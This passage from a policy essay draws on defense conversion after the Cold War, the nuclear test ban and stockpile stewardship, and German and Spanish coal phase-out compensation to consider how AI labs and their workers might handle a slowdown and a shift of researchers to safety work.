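In 1993 the defense secretary, Les Aspin, invited the heads of the largest contractors to dinner at the Pentagon. Norman Augustine, who ran Martin Marietta, recalled in WBUR's *The last supper* (2023) that when he asked why they were there, Aspin told him he would find out in 15 minutes and probably wouldn't like it. Aspin's deputy, William Perry, then showed a chart listing more companies than the budget could support. He predicted that some would go out of business and encouraged the companies to merge. Soon afterwards he told Aviation Week, in *From The Archives*, that most parts of the market would shrink to a third of their peak size.

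The value of military mergers rose from about $300 million in 1991 to $14.2 billion in 1993, according to Korb. Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta, and Northrop bought Grumman. Powers and Markusen report that the number of contractors accounting for two thirds of the Pentagon's purchases fell from 17 to 8.

The Pentagon helped pay for these mergers. In July 1993 John Deutch, its head of acquisition, decided that companies could bill the government for restructuring costs, such as closing plants, moving equipment and laying off workers, if the merger was likely to save the Pentagon money. Deutch did not publicly announce the policy, which critics called "payoffs for layoffs," and Korb reports that Congress found out nine months later, when Martin Marietta asked for about $60 million toward its purchase of General Dynamics' space division.

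The Pentagon expected the payments to save it far more than they cost. GAO's *Defense Industry Restructuring Costs Paid, Savings Realized, and Means to Ensure Benefits* (1998) covers seven mergers for which the Pentagon had paid $315 million by the end of 1997. The Pentagon claimed savings of $2.46 billion. GAO's auditors agreed that the companies' costs had fallen by hundreds of millions of dollars, but nobody could work out how much of this had reached the government in lower prices. Lockheed Martin credited its merger with cutting 1,153 support jobs at one division in 1995, although Lockheed had already planned to cut 849 jobs there.

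Still, the Pentagon would have come out ahead even if only 13% of the claimed savings were real and depended on the payments. But many of these mergers would probably have happened anyway. Mullins cites a statistical study by Ryan Brady and Victoria Greenfield that reached this conclusion, and earlier work by Nayantara Hensel that found defense mergers followed mergers in the wider economy more closely than they followed defense spending.

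Two deals that account for about 60% of the $315 million came before the reimbursement policy. Hughes bought General Dynamics' missile division in 1992, and Martin Marietta agreed to buy General Electric's aerospace business that November. The payments may have sped up plant closures after these mergers, but they can't have caused the mergers.

The policy also had a political drawback as a way to shrink an industry, because it rewarded companies for remaining arms makers and left fewer, larger ones. Korb noted that Lockheed Martin had 200,000 employees and facilities in nearly every state after buying another contractor, Loral. By Olson's logic, a few large companies can organize against the next round of cuts more easily than many small ones. If regulators encouraged AI labs to merge as part of a slowdown, they would have fewer companies to watch, but each would be harder to overrule.

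### The Technology Reinvestment Project

The Technology Reinvestment Project, which began in 1993, was the government's main effort to help arms companies move into new work. It paid for "dual-use" research, which could lead to both military and civilian products. One project developed a generator for hybrid engines that could make tanks harder to detect by their heat and city buses less polluting.

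Companies had to apply in teams that combined defense firms with commercial firms, universities or national laboratories. They had to pay at least half the cost and show that the technology could become commercially viable within five years. Independent reviewers chose the winners. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Dual-Use Dilemma* puts the average award at about $5.8 million and reports that participants added $1.33 for every federal dollar. The project awarded nearly $1 billion in three rounds, according to SSTI's *TRP Review Finds Benefits*.

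President Clinton called the program "Operation Restore Jobs," but the officials who designed it had never thought of it as a jobs program, and research grants were a slow way to replace lost jobs. Unions and peace groups lost interest when the jobs didn't appear. Large contractors disliked having to bring in commercial firms that might become competitors, and many companies preferred the tax breaks that Republicans were offering. Because reviewers chose projects on merit, members of Congress couldn't direct money to their own districts, so few of them had a reason to defend the program.

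The project also had to satisfy two incompatible demands. Since the money came from the defense budget, the project's managers had to show that each grant met a military need. Research that no company would have done without a grant was the easiest to justify, but it was usually too specialized to sell to civilians. If a product had obvious commercial promise, critics could say that the company would have developed it anyway and that the grant had only saved it money.

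After Republicans won Congress in 1994, they required more military control over the choice of projects and then ended the program in fiscal year 1996. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD's Dual-Use Strategy* (1997) explains that the program's critics accepted the aim of using more commercial technology, but thought its concern with civilian markets had taken it too far from the Pentagon's mission.

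A later review, paid for by the agency that had run the program, covered 112 of the 133 technology development projects and found that a third had already led to commercial products. A third had also gone into military service, compared with an estimated 18% for ordinary defense research. These are good results for a research program, but they don't show that any arms maker became a different kind of company. Few of the 25 California suppliers had used any federal conversion program.

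The project lacked buyers. In the 1960s the Pentagon and NASA had helped create the market for computer chips by agreeing to buy them early at high prices. Nobody in the 1990s promised to buy hybrid buses. The money saved on defense could have paid for some, but Foreign Policy In Focus calculated that 80% of the $81 billion saved went to reduce the federal deficit.

### What happened to the workers

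Laid-off defense workers typically took pay cuts of 20 to 40%, according to Powers and Markusen, and a sizable minority lost half their earnings or more. Engineers and older workers had particular trouble finding new work. *Aerospace Layoffs Lead to Chronic Joblessness*, a Los Angeles Times article, describes a California study in which 41% of engineers and 42% of workers over 55 were unemployed for 27 weeks or more.

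It is less clear that defense workers did worse than other people who lost good factory jobs. In *Special Government Assistance to Defense-Dependent Industry Workers*, Schoeni and Dardia (1998) used California's administrative records to compare aerospace workers with other durable-goods workers. Some aerospace workers suffered badly, but the two groups fared about the same overall, so Schoeni and Dardia questioned whether defense workers needed special programs. *Laid-Off Workers in a Time of Structural Change* (1996) found especially sharp pay cuts among people from declining industries in Massachusetts, but its sample was people who had asked the government for help finding work, so it probably left out those who found good jobs quickly.

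The US government's conversion initiative spent $3.4 billion on former soldiers and the Pentagon's civilian staff, but only $159 million on retraining and placing workers from private companies. That is about $114 for each of the 1.4 million private jobs lost, although these workers could also use general unemployment programs. A typical retraining course lasted 9 to 12 weeks. Counselors often gave people a standard list of growing occupations instead of assessing their existing skills.

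The best local programs started from the workers' existing skills. The Electric Boat submarine yard in Connecticut laid off more than 6,000 people after 1989. Unions and local agencies found that many shipyard skills were close to those used in construction, and arranged for the state to certify workers in the building trades. Other workers took short courses in computer-controlled machining or installing fiber-optic cable. Local officials had earlier tried to revive the area through tourism, and some former shipbuilders ended up in low-paid casino jobs.

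### Soviet factories without customers

The Soviet government ordered conversion on a much larger scale. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that his country would begin to convert its arms industry. Planners wanted civilian goods to make up about 60% of the industry's output by 1995, up from about 40% in 1988. The arms ministries already made the country's televisions and many of its household appliances. They now took over factories that built machinery for food processing and light industry. Plants that had specialized in missiles or aircraft received orders for goods such as refrigerators and baby carriages.

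The plans specified what to make, but hardly anyone had asked who would buy it or at what price. A plant designed to make small numbers of very precise parts could produce a baby carriage only at great expense, and the state couldn't afford new machinery. In 1992 the Russian government cut its weapons orders by about two thirds, while shoppers gained access to better imported goods. Inflation reduced the value of the loans meant to pay for conversion. Many directors kept their staff on tiny or late wages and waited for military orders to return. Civilian production at the arms plants fell as well.

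The whole Russian economy was collapsing at the time, so even a well-designed plan might have failed. Still, American and Soviet arms makers both lacked other customers after decades of serving one, even though they could often make other products.

### The weapons laboratories and the test ban

America's nuclear weapons laboratories never had to find another customer. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California design the explosive core of nuclear weapons, and Sandia does most of the engineering around it. Until 1992 they checked their designs by exploding them, and the United States carried out more than 1,000 tests in all. A ban on test explosions would take away the laboratories' most important experiment.

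The directors of the weapons laboratories had helped block a test ban before. In 1978, while President Carter was negotiating a comprehensive ban, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore told him that the country couldn't maintain its weapons without testing. Carter weakened his position, and Harold Agnew of Los Alamos later took credit for changing his mind. Other officials had opposed the ban too, but few people could challenge the directors on whether a warhead would work.

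By the 1990s the laboratories were in a weaker position. Congress suspended nuclear testing in 1992 and allowed only a limited number of further tests before a planned end in 1996. With the Soviet Union gone, budgets were falling and nobody was ordering new warheads. In 1995 an official task force recommended that Livermore gradually give up its weapons design work.

The Clinton administration offered the laboratories another way to do their job. Under the Stockpile Stewardship program, they would judge the condition of the weapons without exploding them. The work has several parts:

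1. Technicians take apart a few warheads of each type every year and look for cracks, corrosion and other signs of age.
2. Scientists test materials and components separately. In some experiments they set off ordinary explosives around plutonium, but in an arrangement that can't start a nuclear chain reaction. In others they take X-ray pictures of a mock warhead as it implodes.
3. Powerful lasers briefly create temperatures and pressures like those inside an exploding weapon.
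4. Supercomputers combine these measurements with records from past tests to predict how an aging warhead would perform.
5. The directors report every year on whether the weapons are still safe and reliable and whether they need to resume testing.

The administration promised about $4.5 billion a year, and the program produced some of the most advanced scientific equipment in the world. Sandia received the first computer to perform a trillion calculations a second. Livermore built the National Ignition Facility, a set of 192 lasers, for about $3.5 billion. In 2022 the facility produced the first controlled fusion reaction to release more energy than the lasers delivered. Clinton decided in 1995 that the country needed all three laboratories.

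In August 1995 Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban on all nuclear test explosions, however small. The laboratories had wanted very small tests to remain legal. Clinton said that their directors had assured him they could maintain the weapons under the ban if the government supported the stewardship program. He also promised that if the directors and other officials lost confidence in an essential weapon, he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty.

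That promise may have mattered as much as the money. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that powerful groups block change when they expect to lose power as well as income. The directors gave up test explosions but kept their authority to judge whether the country could do without testing. An AI lab might similarly accept a speed limit more readily if its own scientists had a formal role in deciding when to relax it, although a lab with a product to sell has a stronger motive to misuse that role.

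It is hard to tell how much the program changed the directors' minds. Congress had already stopped testing, so by 1995 the directors were choosing between a ban with new machines and a probable ban without them. Independent physicists advising the government had also concluded that the small explosions weren't necessary.

The program also gave the laboratories only a partial stake in the treaty, with good reason to tolerate the test ban but much less reason to fight for it. If testing had resumed, they would have lost the best argument for their most expensive machines, but they would probably have kept much of their funding and received more for the tests.

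Their behavior in 1999 fits this reading. When the Senate considered the treaty that October, the three directors testified that they couldn't guarantee the stewardship program would succeed, and the treaty's opponents cited their doubts. The directors then issued a joint statement expressing confidence that a fully funded program could maintain the weapons without testing. The treaty lost by 51 votes to 48, far short of the two-thirds majority it needed. The directors' doubts contributed to the defeat, but so did Republican doubts about whether small secret tests could be detected and the leadership's decision to call the vote at short notice.

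The United States has nonetheless conducted no nuclear test explosions since September 1992, and successive presidents continued the moratorium for decades after the Senate's vote. In October 2025 President Trump called for testing to resume, though his energy secretary then said the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions. A moratorium is easier to end without a ratified treaty. The stewardship program has let each president continue the moratorium without admitting any loss of military strength.

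Critics of nuclear weapons objected that the program gave the laboratories too much. It gave them more money than they had received for comparable work in an average year of the Cold War, and it trained a new generation of weapons scientists. India, which refused to sign the treaty, complained that the treaty let the nuclear powers keep improving their weapons with computers and laboratory experiments. The program did preserve weapons skills, as its designers intended. It helped end test explosions by paying generously to keep the laboratories behind them going. People who wanted fewer explosions could call that a success, but not those who wanted the laboratories to shrink or convert.

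### What an AI lab could still use

An organization's prospects after it changes purpose depend on which of its staff, equipment and customers are still useful. The table shows this for the arms makers, the weapons laboratories and an AI lab that had to stop training more capable models but could keep its existing ones in service.

| Organization | Staff | Equipment | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
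| Submarine yard | Many trades carry over to construction | Little civilian use | The navy, with few others waiting |
| Soviet arms factory | Skilled, but used to small numbers of precise parts | Too costly for consumer goods, with no money to replace it | The state, which stopped ordering |
| Weapons laboratory | Physicists study the same weapons by other means | New computers and lasers replace test explosions | The same government, with a new budget |
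| AI lab | Product, security and operations staff keep their jobs, while some researchers must change fields | Chips can run existing models or safety experiments | Users of existing models, but few buyers of safety research |

The AI lab does better on this test than the shipyard or the factory. A chip used to train a new model can run existing models for customers the next day. Most of the staff who sell, secure and run the current models would still have work. The lab could also keep earning money, as long as the limit also applied to its rivals.

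Scale makes conversion difficult because Anthropic's contracts for computing power are based on the expectation of rapid growth. Safety experiments could use some of the excess capacity, but labs now fund most safety research with money they earn or raise by advancing capabilities. A lab that converted to safety would, like a Soviet factory with a new product and no buyers, have nobody to pay for its work unless a government bought the research or the law required it.

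Chips that are easy to move to safety work are also easy to move back to capabilities work. The California suppliers thought they needed a few months to return to full production of weapons parts. An AI lab that had kept its chips and researchers together could restart a training run in days, so other countries and companies would want to monitor its chips continuously. A training run inside a data center gives outsiders no comparable signal to a weapons test, since a laboratory that broke the test ban would have had to set off an explosion, which instruments around the world could probably have detected.

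## Compensating owners, workers and regions for the end of coal

When the United States ended nuclear test explosions, it gave its weapons laboratories new machines and a new program. Governments that close coal mines and power plants rarely have anything similar to offer, so several have paid the people who lose from the closures. Coal is a useful comparison for AI because governments wanted plants closed for the harm they did to everyone else, even though many were still making money.

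Just transition is policy that divides the costs of closing an industry fairly, with particular attention to its workers and regions. The idea came from the American labor movement. In the early 1990s Tony Mazzocchi, a leader of the oil, chemical and atomic workers' union, called for a public fund to support workers who lost their jobs because of environmental rules and to pay for their education. He compared it to Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up toxic waste. Unions have since insisted on fair payments and a fair procedure, in which they and employers negotiate the terms with the government.

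Owners, workers and regions lose different things when coal ends. An owner loses the profits a plant would have made and may have to restore a mine sooner than planned. Owners can sue, and they know much more about their plants' finances than the government does. Miners lose their wages and much of the value of their skills, but their unions can strike and campaign. A mining town loses taxes, customers and young people, and it can't relocate as a miner can. But its voters live close together, so a party that angers them can lose seats.

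### Germany's coal bargain

When Germany decided in 2011 to speed up its exit from nuclear power, the plants' owners sued, and the government eventually paid them more than €2.4 billion. It wanted to avoid a repeat with coal, which still produced over a third of the country's electricity in 2018. That June it appointed a coal commission of 31 people from unions, energy companies, environmental groups, coal regions and other interests. The commission's decisions needed a two-thirds majority, so no camp could impose a plan on the others (Scott, Ngo Thuy and colleagues, 2022, *Coal Phase-Out in Germany*).

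The commission reported in January 2019, and parliament turned most of its plan into law in July 2020. Germany would stop burning coal for electricity by 2038. Coal regions would get about €40 billion over the same period for purposes such as public transport, broadband, research institutes and early retirement for workers. The two main producers of lignite, a soft brown coal, would get €4.35 billion. Owners of hard coal plants would compete in auctions for payments to close.

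Lignite contains so little energy for its weight that it isn't worth carrying far, so the big plants stand close to their mines and neither can run without the other. Two companies, RWE in the west and LEAG in the east, controlled 90% of the lignite capacity. The government thought an auction between them would hardly be competitive and might close plants in an order that didn't suit the mines. Instead, it negotiated and promised RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion. In return, the companies accepted a closing date for each plant and gave up the right to challenge the terms in court.

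### How a closure auction sets the price

In a closure auction, owners state how much they want for closing a plant, and the government accepts the lowest bids. The least an owner will accept is roughly the profit the plant would otherwise have made plus any extra cost of closing early. The government doesn't know this figure. In an invented example, the government wants to close 1,000 megawatts (MW) of capacity, and the owners of four 500 MW plants submit sealed bids.

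| Plant | Lowest payment the owner would accept, per MW | Bid if owners are candid | Bid if owners guess their rivals' bids well |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €30,000 | €30,000 | €85,000 |
| B | €50,000 | €50,000 | €85,000 |
| C | €90,000 | €90,000 | €90,000 |
| D | €120,000 | €120,000 | €120,000 |
| Cost of closing A and B | | €40 million | €85 million |

If everyone bids honestly, the government closes A and B for €40 million. But each winner receives what it bid, so the owner of A has a reason to ask for more than €30,000. She can safely ask for just under €90,000, above which C is cheaper. If she asks for €95,000, the government closes B and C instead and she gets nothing. The auction doesn't reveal exactly what A's owner would accept, but it keeps her from asking for more than C's owner would take. In a private negotiation, she could claim to need €120,000, and the government would have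 trouble proving otherwise.

The auction stops working if the government wants to close all four plants, or if only A and B bid, because every bid then wins and only a legal maximum limits the price. Germany held auctions both with and without real competition. The figures come from the federal network regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity* (2020), *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021) and *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023), and from the auction schedule that Scott and colleagues give.

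| Auction | Legal maximum per MW | Capacity wanted | Capacity that won | Winning bids per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, December 2020 | €165,000 | 4,000 MW | 4,788 MW | €66,259 on average |
| Third, July 2021 | €155,000 | 2,480 MW | 2,133 MW | €102,799 on average |
| Seventh, August 2023 | €89,000 | 542 MW | about 280 MW | €45,000 to €85,200 |

The first auction attracted more bids than it needed, and the average winner got only 40% of the maximum. Too few owners entered the third auction, so every bid won, including at least one at the full €155,000, and the average price rose by 55%. Different plants took part and the electricity market had changed, so the lack of competition may not explain the whole increase.

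The law discouraged owners from waiting for a better price. The maximum price fell from €165,000 in the first auction to €89,000 in the seventh, after which owners would get nothing. From the fifth auction onward, the regulator could also make up any shortfall by ordering plants to stop burning coal without compensation, starting with the oldest. The last auction fell 262 MW short, so in 2023 the regulator ordered the energy company EnBW to stop burning coal at a plant of nearly 780 MW, with 30 months' notice. Over the seven rounds, owners won payments for about 10.7 GW, and the regulator ordered another 1.4 GW to stop burning coal without compensation.

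The auctions also had a flaw in how they ranked bids. The regulator divided each bid by the plant's past carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt. Suppose a modern plant that runs most of the year emits 4,000 tonnes per megawatt and bids €80,000, or €20 a tonne. An old plant that runs only on busy days emits 1,500 tonnes and bids €45,000, or €30 a tonne, so the modern plant wins. Some of the early winners had operated for less than ten years, while older and less efficient plants stayed open. Frontier Economics' *How (not) to auction the phase-out of coal* calls this outcome clearly inefficient. The rule does favor closing plants that emit a lot, but part of the emissions saving disappears if an older plant runs more to replace the lost electricity.

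Still, the auctions were cheap, costing about €700 million by early 2023, according to Hertie School's *Coal phase-out auctions have cost Germany only about 700 million euros* (2023). The payment to RWE for about 8,800 MW of lignite capacity comes to roughly €295,000 per megawatt, nearly three times the average in the third auction. Some of the difference is justified, because lignite plants are cheaper to run and the deal also covers changes to the mines. But Srivastav and Zaehringer (2024), in *The economics of coal phaseouts*, warn that private negotiations can lead to excessive payments because owners know more than governments. They also conclude that auctions won't work where a few companies own most of the plants, so Germany had no easy way to find out the lowest payment RWE would have accepted.

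### The charge of overpayment

Critics said Germany was paying companies to close plants that would soon have lost money anyway. Matthes, Hermann and Mendelevitch (2020), in *Assessment of the planned compensation payments for decommissioning German lignite power plants*, calculated payments using rules they considered generous. They estimated that LEAG would get about €1 billion too much. RWE would get €0.9 billion too much if changing its mines cost €1 billion, but about the right amount if it cost €2 billion.

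The German government kept its formula for lignite compensation secret until Greenpeace obtained it through an information request. Ember's *Germany's flawed assumptions behind €4.4bn lignite compensation* (2021), which Greenpeace commissioned, objected to three assumptions. The government had used electricity and carbon prices from 2017 to 2019 instead of 2020, assumed that closing a plant early saved none of its fixed costs, and paid for four or five years of lost profits when Ember thought three were enough. Changing any one of these would have cut the €4.4 billion to between €2.1 billion and €2.8 billion, and changing all three would have cut it to €343 million.

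The European Commission, which must approve large payments by EU governments to individual companies, also had doubts and opened an investigation in March 2021. It questioned, among other things, whether the plants would have run for another 48 to 70 years without the coal law. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024) describes how Germany responded in December 2022 with a new calculation, which covered only RWE's earliest closures and counted lost profits only up to 2026. Germany estimated the present value of those profits at €2.2 billion, and that of the compensation, which RWE would receive in installments over ten years, at €1.7 billion. The Commission excluded the 2026 profits as too uncertain, but the remaining €2.0 billion still exceeded the compensation, and it approved the payment in December 2023.

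That answers the claim that RWE gave up too little to justify the money, but the new calculation relied on later prices, including some from the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The average price of electricity in Germany rose from €30.5 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €235.4 in 2022. The negotiators in 2020 could not have foreseen this, and on the evidence they had, the payments look too high. Critics who expected lignite to lose money soon were also wrong about 2022.

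The decision also found that Germany probably didn't have to pay RWE anything. German law lets the state restrict the use of property for environmental reasons. By their closing dates, 14 of RWE's 16 units would have fully recovered their original cost in the company's accounts. The other two opened in 2012, when RWE should have known that climate policy might shorten their lives, and RWE would still have had several years' notice of their closure. Even if a court had disagreed about those two, their remaining value in 2030 would have been about €570 million.

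RWE said it would have fought a forced closure in court. The €2.6 billion therefore bought an end to the legal risk and a timetable that everyone could plan around. That may have been worth the money, but the payment reflects RWE's power to cause delay more than any loss that Germany should, in fairness, have compensated.

In October 2022 RWE agreed to close its three newest units in 2030 instead of 2038, and RWE's *European Commission approves compensation for early phase-out of coal* (2023) confirms that it got no additional compensation. But the government let two older units run 15 months longer while electricity was expensive, and argued that the extra income helped offset the later losses.

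Germany no longer plans to pay LEAG a fixed sum for lost profits. Clean Energy Wire's *Analysis finds eastern German lignite plants will become economically unviable soon* reports a forecast that the eastern plants could run at a loss from 2024 and be worth nothing by 2030. If the forecast was right, a fixed payment would have compensated LEAG for profits it would not have made. Under the version the European Commission approved in November 2025, Germany first pays LEAG for the definite costs of closing early, including support for employees. It will calculate the lost profits by a formula when each plant closes, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*. The €1.75 billion is now a ceiling, and nobody will know the final cost for years because LEAG's last plants close in 2038.

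The auctions could also have overpaid owners. According to ClientEarth (2021), an environmental law group, the European Commission approved them in November 2020 because it expected competition to prevent overpayment overall, although both the Commission and Germany accepted that a few owners might get too much. Worse, according to Scott and colleagues, the hope of a payment may have kept some loss-making plants open longer. A government can limit this by announcing early that payments will shrink and then end, as Germany did.

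A 2019 Dutch law gave coal plants time to stop burning coal, until 2030 for the newest, but no general compensation. RWE and Uniper, another German energy company, demanded billions of euros through international arbitration. SOMO's *Research undermines billion euro "compensation" claims by German energy companies* argued that both companies had sharply reduced the value of these plants in their own accounts years before the law. Both later dropped their claims. The Dutch approach cost the public less than Germany's but led to years of litigation, which the German payments were meant to prevent.

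### Spain's agreement with its coal miners

Spain's coal mines employed close to 100,000 people in the mid-20th century and fewer than 1,700 by 2017. The remaining mines depended on subsidies that EU rules were about to end. In October 2018, after six weeks of talks, the Socialist government signed a Just Transition Agreement with the unions and mining companies to close 28 mines. The agreement included €250 million in support and investment between 2019 and 2027.

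Miners over 48, or with 25 years of service, could retire early. The others would get €10,000, 35 days' pay for every year worked, and retraining. Mining towns would get money for new businesses and for cleaning up the land.

Spain held a general election in April 2019, three months after the agreement became law. *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy*, by Bolet, Green and González-Eguino, uses that election to study how mining towns responded to the agreement. It compares 108 municipalities in or near the mining areas with 416 others in the same three provinces (Asturias, León and Teruel) over five elections from 2008 to 2019.

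Mining towns had long favored the Socialists, so comparing vote shares in 2019 alone would have revealed little about the agreement's effect. The study instead compared how much the share had changed in each group. With invented numbers, if the Socialists gained 5 points in ordinary towns and 6.8 points in mining towns, the estimated effect would be 1.8 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the agreement. The gap between them had been steady in earlier elections, which makes the assumption plausible.

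The actual estimate of the Socialists' gain was also about 1.8 percentage points. That is small, but a loss might have seemed more likely, since the government was closing the towns' best-known industry and voters usually punish governments when local jobs disappear. The estimate was similar when the researchers compared mining towns with the whole of Spain, and the gains were smaller in places farther from the mines.

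Payments to individual miners don't seem to explain the result, because the gain was no larger in towns where miners made up more of the population. The gain was larger in Asturias, where 31% of mining workers belonged to a union, than in León and Teruel, where about 20% did. Bolet and colleagues think the unions helped by holding local meetings to explain the deal. Their interviews support this, but Asturias may differ from the other two provinces in many ways besides union membership. Other changes in mining towns before the election, such as in campaign spending, could also account for part of the 1.8-point gain.

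Most of the money was still to come in April 2019, so the study measured how voters reacted to a promise. It doesn't show whether the towns recovered, or whether people there would have voted the same way five years later. The coal industry was also about to lose its subsidies, so the unions could hardly have saved the mines by refusing to sign, and the government could present itself as helping with a loss that was coming anyway.

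### Why people doubt promises of help

The Spanish minister gained the unions' trust partly by being honest about a closing date they disliked. In *Uncertain Futures* (2023), the political scientists Alexander Gazmararian and Dustin Tingley draw on surveys and interviews with Americans, including people in fossil fuel communities. They argue that many people resist the energy transition because they doubt that the promised jobs and support will arrive or survive a change of government. This is the commitment problem again, because later governments decide whether to keep paying. They discuss remedies such as laws that are hard to reverse, benefits that people can see early, and local control over the money.

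Giving money to the whole community may also make the offer more attractive. Bolet and colleagues cite surveys in the United States and India in which people in coal regions preferred spending that helped everyone there over payments to the affected workers alone. People may be less likely to regard a new clinic or business park as a bribe.

American workers have reason to doubt that they would be compensated. Since 1962 the United States has promised help, through Trade Adjustment Assistance, to people who lose their jobs to imports. The original conditions were so strict that no group of workers qualified until 1969, and union leaders came to call the program "burial insurance." Mathematica's 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department found that participants earned less over four years than similar laid-off workers, partly because they spent time training instead of working.

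The economist Benjamin Hyman later reached a more favorable conclusion. Some officials reviewing applications were more lenient than others, so whether workers qualified depended partly on luck. Hyman found that workers whose applications succeeded earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. The program may therefore have helped the people who got into it, but many never did, and its authority to accept new groups of workers lapsed in July 2022. Both facts could make workers less likely to believe the next promise.

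European coal regions have had mixed results too. Balkan Green Energy News summarizes a European Court of Auditors review of EU support for these regions from 2014 to 2020. The main regional fund created few jobs compared with the number of unemployed people. Laid-off workers could take EU-funded training courses, but the auditors lacked data on how many did, so it is hard to know whether the courses helped. In most of the regions, laid-off workers found a fairly good job market. The review covers support that came before the Just Transition Fund, which the EU set up in 2020 with €19.3 billion, and the auditors wanted to draw lessons for that fund.

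### How AI differs from coal

Miners have a stronger claim to compensation than most lab employees. If Spain had divided its entire €250 million among the 1,677 miners and subcontractors who stood to lose their jobs, each would have received about €150,000. The average holding at Anthropic is more than 200 times that. A 45-year-old miner in León may have no comparable employer nearby, while a capabilities researcher can expect offers from other technology companies even if every lab slows down.

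Cleaners, data center technicians and construction workers are more like coal miners than AI researchers are, because they could lose their jobs in a slowdown and have no shares to sell. A town that expected years of taxes from a data center would lose that revenue. A just transition for AI would start with these people, but they have little influence over what the labs do. Few places depend on AI as mining towns depended on coal, and many voters have been rejecting data centers.

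Lab employees have few votes but more bargaining power than miners, because they can take their skills to a rival or another country, while miners' work is tied to where the coal is. The labs have no equivalent of the Spanish unions, which could negotiate for their members and then persuade them to accept the result. The employees who organized "Pacing the Frontier" might be able to persuade their colleagues, but nobody has authorized them to make a deal.

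As owners, the frontier labs resemble RWE and LEAG more than the hard coal companies. They are few and know far more about their costs and plans than any government does. An auction among them would have little competition, so a government would probably have to negotiate and risk paying too much. It could perhaps still hold auctions for computing capacity that many smaller companies own.

An AI lab's lost profits would also be much harder to estimate than a lignite company's were. Coal plants sell a standard product at a published price, yet estimates of what Germany owed ranged from €343 million to €4.35 billion. Anthropic's value more than quadrupled between February and November 2026. A lump sum based on the November valuation could be several times too large or too small. LEAG's arrangement is a better model, with definite costs paid first, lost profits calculated later by an agreed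 formula, and a ceiling on the total.

The finding about RWE's legal rights suggests how a government could pay less compensation. An owner who has had fair warning and time to recover an investment has a weaker claim to compensation for it. European and American property law differ, but this reasoning can apply under both. AI chips lose most of their value within several years, far sooner than a power plant does, so if a law gave the labs a few years' notice, they could recover much of the cost of their existing machines. They would have a weak case for compensation on contracts they signed after their chief executives had called for a slower pace.

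Long notice has a serious drawback in AI, however. A lab with several years' notice of a speed limit would have a reason to train the most capable models it could before the limit took effect. RWE's extra 15 months of burning lignite released a known amount of carbon dioxide, but nobody can say in advance how dangerous those models would be.

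## Moving researchers from capabilities to safety

Finding new work for a capabilities researcher should be easier than finding it for a coal miner, because safety research needs many of the same skills and is often done at the same lab. Researchers with less to do during a slowdown could help work out when it would be safe to speed up again. But the safety field is small, and moving a researcher to a safety team slows her lab's capabilities work only if nobody replaces her.

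### The size of the safety field

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on related work such as policy and advocacy. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, or roughly eight for every technical safety researcher, although some people belong to both groups.

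These numbers are rough. The author looked at the team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications of 70 technical organizations and made an intuitive guess for each. Commenters found the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind surprisingly low, and the author agreed that the method misses people who work on safety only some of the time. Another commenter noticed that the author's estimates for past years rose with each revision, and inferred that the true count for 2025 might be 50 to 100% higher, or between 900 and 1,200.

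The AI safety field is growing by about 21% a year, but capabilities research is probably growing faster. One commenter estimated capabilities growth at 30 to 40% a year, based on the labs' headcounts and the number of published papers. If safety grew by 21% a year and capabilities by 35%, the safety field would be 2.6 times as large after five years, but there would be about 40% fewer safety researchers per capabilities researcher.

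### Who is joining

Fellowships are a common way into AI safety. The best documented is MATS, which pairs fellows with experienced researchers for about three months. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 program, according to MATS, and it made about 120 offers. Anthropic has taken more than 200 people into its safety fellowship since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from it. OpenAI began a pilot fellowship for outside researchers in September 2026.

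*From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), reports an even larger number of applicants. The fellows write policy proposals, for example on how the government should test frontier models. The 3,700 applications show a great deal of interest in AI policy, but they are weak evidence of how many engineers would leave a lab to do safety research.

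MATS's selection process is better evidence that there are more capable people than places. A language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell short, and a second round of scoring reduced the pool to about 600, who could then apply to individual mentors. If we assume, for illustration, that half of those 600 could have done useful research, MATS turned away about 180 capable people in a single admissions cycle. MATS has since gone from two programs a year to three, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*.

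These programs mostly aim at newcomers. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* invites people to "launch your career," and OpenAI wants its fellowship to develop the next generation of talent. Recruiting newcomers makes the safety field larger but doesn't move anyone out of capabilities research.

### Who is leaving capabilities work

Nobody seems to have counted how often researchers stop doing capabilities research to work on safety. The largest documented case is Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects in November 2026, equal to about a sixth of the technical safety field in 2025. But Anthropic announced the transfer together with a delay in pretraining that may end in January, and some of these employees may then return to their old teams.

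Other researchers have moved one at a time, and some have not stayed long. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who helped create ChatGPT, left for Anthropic in August 2024 to focus on alignment. He left Anthropic six months later and soon became chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a new company that develops AI models.

People also move from safety to capabilities. Amodei was a lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 list of research questions, and now runs a frontier AI company. Fellowships may add to this movement by supplying labs with recruits. The cohort breakdown in MATS's 2025 survey of its former fellows implies that about 86 of 106 had worked at a frontier lab. Nearly all of the 106 also counted as having worked for an AI safety organization, presumably because a lab's safety team fits both descriptions.

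The survey is weak evidence because successful alumni were more likely to answer, and its written summary gives a lower range for safety organizations than its breakdown does. It also doesn't show what the alumni do at the labs. Even if a lab hires someone for her safety research, it can later ask her to work on something else, and by then she will own shares that she would lose if she refused and left.

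### Why more of them don't move

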